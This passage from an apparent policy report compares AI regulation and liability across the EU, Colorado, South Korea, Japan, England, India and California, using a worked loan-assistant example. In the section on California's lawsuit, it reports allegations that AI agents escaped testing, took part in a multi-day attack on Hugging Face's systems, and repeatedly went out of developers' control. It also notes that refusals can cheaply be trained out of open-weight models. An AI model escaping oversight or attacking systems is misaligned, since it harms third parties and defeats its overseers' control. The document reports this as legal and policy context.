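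A substantial modification has the same effect. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Moving the cut-off within a range that the software firm had already tested wouldn't count. Retraining the assistant on the bank's own past decisions probably would, because the assistant could pick up the bank's old biases.

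A bank can also become a provider without writing any code, by changing a system's purpose. Suppose that instead of buying the loan assistant, it tells its loan officers to paste applications into a general office chatbot and ask for a score. This use turns a chatbot that wasn't high-risk into a high-risk system, so the bank now needs a conformity assessment for a product that it didn't build and can't look inside.

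When this happens, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union made this duty much more specific in July. The supplier must hand over adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

However, none of this applies if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It seems fair that a chatbot company shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out. But the exception is very easy to use, because a company can put one sentence in its terms and owe nothing to a bank that ignores it. That sentence shouldn't be enough to exempt a company that knows from its own records that hundreds of banks are scoring applicants with its chatbot.

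A company can also acquire duties for a model it didn't make by bringing that model into the EU. Normally, a developer keeps the duties for its model when another firm builds it into a product for the EU. But according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if the developer explicitly excludes the EU market, the firm that brings the model into the EU becomes responsible for it. A small software firm that downloads a free model without reading the licence could therefore have to document training it had no part in.

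### The one-third rule

Article 25 covers changes to systems, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* cover changes to models. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Sources differ on how firm the one-third threshold is. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a presumption within a case-by-case test of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the threshold as the condition itself. A firm well below it is probably safe on either reading, unless its modification has made the model far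 more dangerous.

A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model trains on.

The model behind the loan assistant has 200 billion parameters, and the AI company trained it on 25 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the line is at a third of that, 10²⁵. The software firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old loan files of about 4,000 tokens each, three times over, or 600 million tokens in total. This takes 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.002% of the original compute. The firm would have to do nearly 14,000 times as much training to reach the line, so the AI company remains the provider of the model and the software firm has duties only for the system.

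**Above the line.** Another firm downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 5 trillion tokens using 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The firm trains it on 2 trillion more tokens of financial documents in all the EU's official languages. This takes 9.6 × 10²² operations, or 40% of the original compute, so the firm becomes the provider of a new model if it offers the result in the EU. Its duties cover only its modification, so it would have to document the extra training, for example, but not the developer's original training.

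The rule lets a firm work out its legal position before it starts, and it spares the thousands of firms that do ordinary fine-tuning from a model provider's paperwork. But compute is a poor measure of how much the risk has changed.

Removing an open-weight model's refusals can take very little extra training, yet it might make the model far more dangerous than training it on 2 trillion tokens of bank reports would. Connecting a model to the internet and to customers' accounts takes no training. The compute threshold also rises with the size of the original model. A firm could use about 100 times as much compute on the 200-billion-parameter model as the other firm used on the small one and still stay below the threshold, although the larger model can probably do more harm.

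A firm that changes a model may also not know what limit applies to it, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. The Commission lets such firms compare their training compute with a third of one of its fixed thresholds instead, though that figure has little to do with the model they changed.

These weaknesses matter less for the loan assistant, because the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system however little training it does, and so has to test the finished product anyway. The gap is larger for products outside the high-risk list, such as a general chatbot fine-tuned to be less cautious. The Commission could keep the one-third threshold for paperwork and require a short set of safety tests from anyone who releases a modified version of a powerful model.

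### Open-source models

The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover those that are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules, so it mostly applies to systems that would have had few duties anyway. A free, open-source loan assistant, for example, would have to meet the same requirements as a commercial one.

The exemption for models is more useful. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for integrators. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use to qualify. Models licensed only for research don't qualify, nor do models that the developer charges for. Models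 powerful enough to pose systemic risks are also excluded, which makes sense because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

The reasoning seems to be that an integrator who has the model itself needs less documentation because they can test it. That is partly true, but testing won't easily reveal what was in the training data or which faults the developer already knew about.

Article 25 removes some of the relief. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and help the provider needs. Open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models aren't. The requirement seems hard to apply when a software firm downloads a model from a website without the developer's knowledge. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) lists an "open-source paradox" among the Act's value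 chain problems, along with responsibility gaps and the transfer of liability.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

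The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines two main roles. A developer makes or sells technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. A deployer uses that technology. The software firm is a developer and the bank is a deployer. The AI company is a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted its model for such decisions, and not if someone built the model into the assistant without the company's actual knowledge.

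Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and how to monitor the system and review its decisions. They must also give notice of material updates and keep version records for three years. If these duties work, the bank will know which version of the assistant it was using when it rejected someone.

The bank must tell applicants that it uses the system. If the bank turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, correct wrong data, and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output. This describes oversight much better than a requirement for "a human in the loop", though the bank only has to offer the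 review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's law mostly sets out who must disclose what to whom and, unlike the EU's, doesn't require a risk management system or a conformity assessment. It also leaves a gap by excluding technology that only summarises information for a person to review, without a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. In the loan example, the software firm could probably avoid the law by switching off the assistant's suggestions and selling it as a summariser. But the assistant might still leave out the page that explains an applicant's income, leading the loan officer to reject the applicant based on an incomplete summary.

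The two laws also treat changes to a system differently. In Colorado, a modification is substantial only if it materially changes what the system is for. If the bank retrained the assistant on its own past decisions but still used it for loans, it would remain a deployer in Colorado but would probably become a provider in the EU. A bank that builds a system purely for its own use isn't a developer in Colorado, but in the EU it would be both provider and deployer, even if a contractor did the work.

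Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and usually must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That might cover answering questions about the law, but it would hardly cover investigating a large lender.

### South Korea and Japan

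South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers businesses that develop AI and businesses that use that AI to offer products or services. Loan screening counts as "high-impact" AI, so the companies that provide it need human oversight and plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. The Act also defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and an affected person as someone whose life, safety or basic rights are significantly affected by the product or service.

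Under these definitions, the bank appears to be a user if it simply buys the assistant and uses it internally, so the law would protect it rather than impose duties on it. Most of the duties would then fall on the software firm, even though the bank sets the cut-off. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), which is unlikely to worry a bank or an AI company.

Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business divide companies into AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. These categories match the AI company, the software firm and the bank almost exactly. Each category has its own recommendations in addition to shared principles. Business users, for example, should stay within the uses that the provider intended. Of the four designs, Japan's makes it easiest for a company to tell which category it belongs to, but there is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

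| In the loan example | EU AI Act | Colorado | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | provider of a general-purpose model | developer, if it meant the model for such decisions | AI development business | AI developer |
| Software firm | provider of a system | developer | AI utilisation business | AI provider |
| Bank | deployer | deployer | apparently a user | AI business user |
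| Applicant | affected person | consumer | affected person | no business role |

An international bank that uses the same AI assistant in all its offices could therefore have detailed duties in Frankfurt, disclosure duties in Denver, very few duties in Seoul and only recommendations in Tokyo.

### Why ordinary users have so few duties

These laws place few duties on individuals. The EU Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot how to improve a loan application has no duties, while a self-employed mortgage broker who uses the same chatbot to advise clients is a deployer. A bank's loan officer has no separate role, so the bank must provide training and support. Colorado's law gives the loan applicant rights but no obligations. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, citizens are expected to try to understand AI, but there is no penalty if they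 don't.

There are good reasons to place few duties on individual users. They rarely have the knowledge or control to prevent a model's faults, and regulators couldn't supervise hundreds of millions of them. When someone deliberately does harm with AI, ordinary criminal law usually applies. For example, an applicant who generates a fake payslip has committed fraud, whatever tool they used.

The EU's new ban on non-consensual intimate images follows this pattern. Providers may not sell systems intended to make such images, or systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Deployers may not use a system to make them. But because private use is exempt, a man who makes a fake nude image of his neighbour at home appears to fall outside the Act. Prosecuting him is a matter for national criminal law. This division seems sensible, provided every member state has a suitable offence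 and enforces it.

### When the supplier won't help

Rules about passing on information are written for cases where one company makes the model and another makes the product. When one company makes both the model and the loan assistant, its model team only has to inform its own product team, and the bank sees only the finished instructions. But that company can't blame a model supplier for a fault.

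In the EU, the supervisor also depends on whether the same company built both the model and the loan assistant. If the AI company built the assistant on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it. If the software firm built the same assistant on a rented model, a national authority would. The bank would remain under national supervision in both cases. Concentrating expertise in the AI Office makes sense when one company controls both the model and the assistant, but two competing loan assistants could have regulators who interpret the same requirement differently.

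The software firm has the hardest position. Its bank customers will want guarantees because they have their own regulators, but the firm has little power to get the same guarantees from a much larger supplier. The Act still makes the firm responsible for showing that the whole assistant, including the model it rents, is accurate, secure and fair.

This year EU lawmakers extended the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and made breaches punishable, as MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations. The final text adds AI models to the list of components that need a written agreement. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures.

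This should help, but how much depends on what the agreement covers. The AI company and the software firm have to specify the "necessary information" themselves, and the AI company will probably write the first draft. If they can't agree, both could be in breach, because the duty to have an agreement falls on both. A regulator that fined the software firm because its supplier wouldn't sign would be punishing the wrong company. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing standard terms that small firms can point to, with known failure modes and version changes included in the necessary information.

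Colorado's attorney general has run into the same difficulty. The office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and Ogletree Deakins (2026) lists the allocation of responsibilities when deployers rely on vendors' tools among the issues in the rulemaking. The statute lets developers protect trade secrets. Under it, a bank need not tell a rejected applicant more than the developer has passed on, so the applicant may learn very little if the developer discloses little.

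But Colorado has one simple requirement that other governments should copy. A developer that withholds information the bank needs for its disclosures must tell the bank, and a bank that withholds trade secrets from an applicant must tell the applicant. The bank then knows that something is missing, without learning the secret, and can ask for it, test for it or buy from someone else.

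## Who pays when several actors contributed to a harm?

Suppose the applicant owns a fruit farm, and the bank, relying on the assistant, wrongly refuses a loan that would have kept the farm running through the winter. The farm fails and she loses 1,000,000. A regulator could enforce every duty in the EU AI Act without recovering any of that money for her, because fines go to the state.

A company must meet its regulatory duties whether or not anyone gets hurt. It owes compensation only after someone is harmed, but it can owe it even if it followed every rule. The EU AI Act deals almost entirely with regulatory duties. Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't address liability in private law. The penalties in California's SB 53 don't compensate anyone.

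Mozilla (2025) splits the problem of compensation along the value chain into three decisions: which kind of liability applies, how the actors share it, and how to handle information that only some of them have.

### What the farmer would have to prove

A claimant usually has to prove that the company was at fault or its product was defective, that this caused the harm, and that the harm led to a loss the law recognises.

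A company is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, however careful its maker was. Claimants often argue both fault and defect. For example, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a woman who is suing OpenAI for negligence, a design defect and a failure to warn.

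To prove fault, the farmer would need to know what each company tested, what it found and what it decided to do. That evidence is in the files of three companies, two of which she has probably never heard of. Each company may also have made a choice that looks reasonable by itself.

Causation can be even harder to establish. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 70, and the farmer should score 76. The AI company's model misreads her payslips, which lowers her score by 4 points. The software firm's trimming loses a page, which takes off another 4. The bank has left on an old setting that wrongly deducts 4 for any gap in income. She scores 64, and the bank refuses her.

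Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. If only one of the three companies had avoided its mistake, the farmer would have scored 68, and the bank would still have refused her. Each company can therefore truthfully argue that its own mistake made no difference, although she would have got the loan if none of them had made a mistake.

She also has to show that the farm would have survived with the loan. Many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss, and someone who was wrongly refused a loan of 500 is unlikely to sue.

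### Dividing a loss of 1,000,000

Suppose the farmer wins anyway, and the court holds the AI company 50% responsible, the software firm 30% and the bank 20%. The software firm is insolvent and can't pay anything.

If liability is separate, each company pays only its own share. The farmer gets 500,000 from the AI company and 200,000 from the bank, and bears the insolvent company's 300,000 herself. If liability is joint, she can claim the full amount from any of the three, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. If the two solvent companies split the missing share in proportion to their own (50 to 20), the AI company ends up paying about 714,000 and the bank about 286,000.

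The main objection to joint liability is that the bank pays 43% more than its share because another company ran out of money. A defendant that was only 1% responsible could have to pay nearly all the damages, so claimants have a reason to sue whoever is richest. California compromises in negligence cases by making liability joint for economic losses and separate for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering.

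Joint liability still seems better for a chain of businesses. The bank chose the software firm and could have checked its finances, while the farmer didn't choose any of the companies. Separate liability would also reward an AI company for selling through small firms with no assets to pay claims. Joint liability leaves the companies to argue about their shares among themselves, which makes sense because they have the records.

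### How a contract moves the cost

Companies in an AI supply chain mainly allocate liability by contract, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). An important tool is the indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses.

Suppose the software firm agreed to indemnify the bank to win its business. To get access to the model, it also accepted standard terms that require it to indemnify the AI company. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain* notes that large providers can often impose terms like these on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The table shows who ends up paying in different situations.

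| Situation | AI company | Software firm | Bank | Farmer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all solvent, no indemnities | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| all solvent, software firm indemnifies both | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| software firm insolvent, separate liability | 500,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| software firm insolvent, joint liability | 714,000 | 0 | 286,000 | 1,000,000 |
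| as above, but AI company indemnifies the bank for up to 100,000 | 814,000 | 0 | 186,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, the smallest company pays for everything, although it was only 30% responsible. A bill that size could easily bankrupt it, and its indemnities would then be worth little or nothing. An indemnity from the AI company would protect the bank much better, but the bank usually has no contract with the AI company.

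The farmer isn't a party to any of these contracts, so they don't reduce what she can claim. But the contracts affect which companies have a reason to prevent the harm. If the AI company has passed all its liability to a solvent software firm, the AI company has little financial reason to correct the model after a court judgment.

Contracts matter in America too. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in 2024 that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, according to Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won’t Be a Savior for Generative AI*. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that made the model, though much depends on whether the deployer fine-tuned it. American courts also tend not to hold the supplier of a sound component liable for a badly designed product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component. This rule is fair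 to suppliers, but it could discourage an AI company from helping a software firm adapt its model safely.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes some of these claims much easier. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove a defect but not fault.

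The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that they must also consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Free and open-source software is exempt if supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for any resulting defect in that product.

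But the farmer can't use the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. She might do better under EU data protection law, which allows claims for financial loss and can make each company involved in unlawful processing liable for all the damage. She would have to show that the companies broke data protection rules.

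Suppose instead that a hospital uses a similar assistant to suggest drug doses, and a wrong dose injures a patient:

1. The patient can claim against the software firm as the manufacturer of the assistant. If the model was defective and made the assistant defective, she can also claim against the AI company as the maker of a component. If the AI company is outside the EU, the importer may be liable too.
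2. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
3. If a company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
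4. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.
5. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and they can't limit their liability to her by contract.

The directive doesn't make the hospital liable merely for using the assistant, though national law may. The hospital could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the assistant outside the software firm's control.

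The presumption in the third step connects liability to regulatory duties, because a company that broke the AI Act's safety requirements could find it harder to defend a claim. But most of the high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so the presumption will be less useful for AI claims at first.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that has paid a claimant can normally recover money from the supplier of a defective component. It can't recover from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it marketed the component if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. The injured person can still sue the supplier.

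This rule was written to help a start-up that sells a component to a large manufacturer. In the loan and hospital examples, though, the small software firm builds the finished product and the large company supplies the component, so the software firm gets no protection.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI and to prove causation in fault-based claims. Since it would have worked alongside national law, it could have helped with some financial losses and discrimination claims that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the farmer's chances still depend heavily on which member state she lives in.

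### England relies on the law it has

In Britain, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended, rather than proposing new rules. The taskforce has government support and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce published a draft in January 2026 and the final statement on 7 July. The statement doesn't bind courts, but they will probably take it seriously.

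The taskforce starts from the premise that AI isn't a legal person, so it can't be liable itself and nobody can be liable on its behalf as an employer is for its staff. Courts therefore have to look at what people and companies did. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

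Developers have more protection when someone else deliberately misuses their AI. They are unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous, or they could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. The more general-purpose the system is, the more extreme the circumstances have to be for its developer to be liable, so the companies whose models can do the most kinds of harm get the most protection. This protection is reasonable for ordinary misuse, since a developer can't anticipate every fraud, but it would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities that only the developer can test for.

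The final statement also answers the farmer's causation problem. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the principle of material contribution, which applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant may then only have to show that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. Each of the three mistakes in the loan example fits, because one alone would leave the farmer at 72 and any two would take her to 68. English courts already use material contribution in cases about industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't use it for AI.

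English law also limits negligence claims for purely financial loss, as Pinsent Masons noted about the draft. The farmer would generally have to show that a company had assumed responsibility towards her, which would be very difficult with the AI company because it never dealt with her.

Patients are in a stronger position because a hospital has a duty to treat them safely that it can't delegate. If a supplier's AI tool harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose and used the tool carefully. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses an example in which a public hospital trust in this position then seeks a contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 law. This arrangement is good for patients because they can sue the one organisation they know and leave it to deal with the supply chain.

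A claimant's own mistakes can reduce compensation but never remove it. The taskforce gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing about serious hazards on it. A bank that ignored the software firm's warnings might also recover less from the firm. The farmer never used the assistant, so it's hard to see what she could have done wrong unless she gave the bank false information.

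A&O Shearman's *AI liability* predicts that evidence and causation will be central to AI disputes, so companies will want good records of their decisions. Existing law develops through cases, and few AI cases have reached the courts, so a claimant may have to pay for the lawsuit that settles how material contribution applies to a chain of AI companies.

### What India's graded liability leaves open

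The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list clear liability rules among their short-term priorities and recommend grading liability by a company's function, the risk it anticipated and its due diligence. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act already exempts intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content if they don't initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content. India's committee thinks this exemption wouldn't cover many AI systems that generate or change content.

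*India AI Governance Guidelines* gives transparency reports, audits and complaint procedures as examples of proportionate responsibilities. These are all regulatory duties, and it isn't clear that graded liability would entitle the farmer to any money. If it did, lawmakers would still have to settle several points:

- **The weights.** The guidelines don't specify how much function, risk and diligence each count. The bank made the final decision about the loan, but the AI company's model may have affected far more people.
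- **The standard of care.** A company might satisfy "due diligence" by following its own safety framework, an industry standard or ordinary practice. Someone would have to decide which is enough.
- **Anticipated risk.** If only risks that a company actually anticipated count, a company that never looked for problems would be better off than one that did.
- **Proof.** The guidelines don't settle whether the farmer must prove carelessness or each company must prove that it was careful.
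- **Missing shares.** If each company pays in proportion to its responsibility, the farmer could lose the insolvent firm's 300,000.

Grading each company's liability by how careful it was can leave the claimant short even if every company is solvent. Suppose the bank shows that it was unusually careful, and a court cuts its share from 20% to 10%. Unless the other companies' shares rise, the farmer loses 100,000. It would be better to guarantee the claimant the full amount, as joint liability does, and grade only what the companies owe one another.

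The committee also notes that a Reserve Bank of India panel recommended tolerance for first-time or one-off AI errors in finance. Such tolerance may be sensible for penalties, because lenders who expect leniency are more likely to report mistakes. But it shouldn't reduce compensation, because the farmer has lost the same amount whether or not the error was the bank's first.

### California's case against OpenAI

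On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* in a San Francisco court. The case is mostly about the July break-in at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked for about two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares.

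According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately tested models without the safeguards in its public versions, used a flawed test environment, and missed signs that agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI says it learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and has obstructed the state's investigation.

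OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though normal precautions can be inadequate.

No court has ruled on the claims yet. California has successfully used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint, but a California judge rejected similar claims against opioid manufacturers in 2021. It's therefore hard to predict how the doctrine will apply to AI agents.

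Barmann also reports that the state wants damages. The complaint's title lists civil penalties, an injunction and an order to remove the nuisance, none of which would directly compensate Hugging Face. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT goes further by claiming negligence and strict liability and requesting damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

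The most important allegation for voluntary frameworks is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and didn't follow its own policies. If the state wins on this point, a company could face legal consequences for breaking a safety promise that no law required it to make. That would make existing promises more credible, but it would also give companies another reason to keep future ones vague.

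### Strict liability, safe harbours and insurance

Lawmakers who want clearer rules have three main options, and they can combine them.

**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm from a defective product, or sometimes from a whole activity, without proof that it was careless. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that product liability encourages safer design because it focuses on product defects rather than developers' often opaque practices. A company also can't protect itself by staying ignorant, since its knowledge matters less.

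In the example of the assistant that causes 800,000 of harm a year across 40 banks, suppose the software firm could prevent all but 50,000 of the harm by spending 100,000 a year on tests. Under a fault rule, a firm that runs the tests pays nothing more, and applicants bear the remaining 50,000. Under strict liability for all the harm, the firm pays 150,000 in total, so it still has a reason to look for a cheap way to prevent the rest.

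The objection is that companies may stop offering useful products. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for AI agents could discourage their use if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of American software to "a dramatic halt", and points out that America has waived liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet services. But a waiver leaves the cost of an injury with the victim unless someone else pays. For COVID vaccines, the American government at least set up a compensation programme.

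Strict liability fits physical injuries better than loan decisions. Even a good AI assistant will sometimes refuse loans to people who would have repaid them, and a single wrong refusal doesn't show that the assistant is defective. It may still make fewer mistakes than the loan officers it replaced.

**A safe harbour** keeps liability based on fault but protects companies that follow a recognised framework. In Ohio, for example, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard has a defence against some claims after a data breach. In AI, a safe harbour would give companies a strong reason to adopt voluntary measures and could make clear to small firms what counts as reasonable care.

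Giving developers a safe harbour for following today's safety frameworks would be a mistake, because developers write the frameworks themselves and mostly leave out everyday harms. For example, an AI company could follow its framework on biological weapons perfectly and still have done nothing to stop its model from misreading payslips.

A safe harbour should therefore cover only the harms that a framework addresses, and only if an outside auditor has confirmed that the company followed it. Even then, a claimant should be able to overcome this protection by showing that the company knew of a danger the framework missed. The other weakness is harder to fix, because if every company in the chain qualifies, nobody is legally at fault and the farmer receives no compensation.

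**Insurance** can pay claims when a company can't. If the software firm had 300,000 of cover for this kind of loss, the farmer would recover everything even under separate liability. An insurer can also charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them until they fix a fault. But insurers need to know how often AI systems cause losses, and companies don't yet record incidents consistently enough for insurers to work that out.

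AI may also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a claim for 1 million. It expects to pay 10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than 20 million. If all 1,000 firms rely on the same model and any fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance a year of owing 1 billion. The average is the same, but far fewer insurers could survive the second case. Insurers could limit how many customers they cover per model, though this would be difficult when a handful of developers supply most of the market.

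Private insurance would also run out in the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Governments already share the risk of nuclear accidents with operators and insurers, and they might have to do the same for frontier models. A bank can take a simpler step now by refusing to buy a loan assistant until the software firm shows that it has enough insurance to pay its share of a serious claim.

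## How can obligations be scaled to risk, size and role?

Insurance, audits and risk assessments cost money, and a cost that OpenAI would barely notice could close a small software firm. But a small firm can also do great harm, so lawmakers can't base duties on size alone.

### Testing one duty: an outside audit

Courts in the EU and India, among others, use a proportionality test to decide whether a government measure goes too far. Versions differ, but they share three steps:

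1. The measure must be able to serve its aim.
2. No lighter measure would serve the aim as well.
3. The benefit must justify the burden.

Suppose a government wants every company that builds or uses AI to hire an outside auditor each year to check that its safeguards work. An audit can serve that aim at a frontier developer. One METR staff member, for example, found a flaw in the monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents within three weeks at the company. But if a bank's only AI is a chatbot that gives opening hours, the auditor would have almost nothing to check. The audit would then barely serve its aim, so the duty fails at the first step.

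California chose a lighter measure than an audit: large developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. This costs very little, but if a developer answers "no", the public learns nothing about whether its safeguards work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, argues that developers can't fully understand the risks alone and that outside evaluators are more independent and more varied. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a full audit, though an audit limited to attacks on the safeguards might be a good one.

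For the third step, suppose an audit costs 1 million and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing 100 billion by a fifth. The audit is worth its cost if that chance would be above 1 in 20,000 without it. This threshold is the same for companies of any size, but smaller ones are less able to afford the audit, since 1 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns 10 billion and 20% for one that earns 5 million. If the smaller company's model is just as dangerous, the audit is just as justified, and the government might have to pay for some of it.

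For the loan assistant, whose fault cost applicants 800,000 a year in the earlier example, the same audit would cost more than the harm it could prevent. The software firm's own tests, at 100,000 a year, would easily pass this comparison. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so for frontier models the third step will remain a matter of judgement, but a regulator should at least publish the numbers it assumed.

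### What should trigger a duty?

No regulator could go through these steps separately for every company and duty, so laws use triggers, such as a numerical threshold for a company or its model.

| Trigger | What it tracks | What it misses | How a company could avoid it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | the scale of the training run | dangerous small models, and abilities gained after training | build on an existing model, or use more compute after release | very fast |
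| Revenue | ability to pay | how dangerous the model is | release a model before sales grow | slowly |
| Measured capability | what the model can do | dangers that nobody tests for | test half-heartedly | the tests date faster than the dangers |
| Field of use | how much a bad decision could hurt someone | dangerous abilities outside the listed uses | describe the product as something else | slowly |
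| Reach | how many people a fault could affect | a few dangerous users | sell through other firms | steadily, as more people use AI |

**Compute** became the most common trigger for rules on frontier models because developers can estimate it before training starts and so know which rules will apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training.

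These compute thresholds exempt nearly all companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold and about 15 between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. The actual numbers may be higher, because many companies don't publish how much compute they use.

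However, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, while the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from threefold to 60-fold. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it will take 10²⁵ in about two years at the threefold rate, or in about seven months at the 60-fold rate. Even if efficiency doubles each year, the same drop will take little more than three years.

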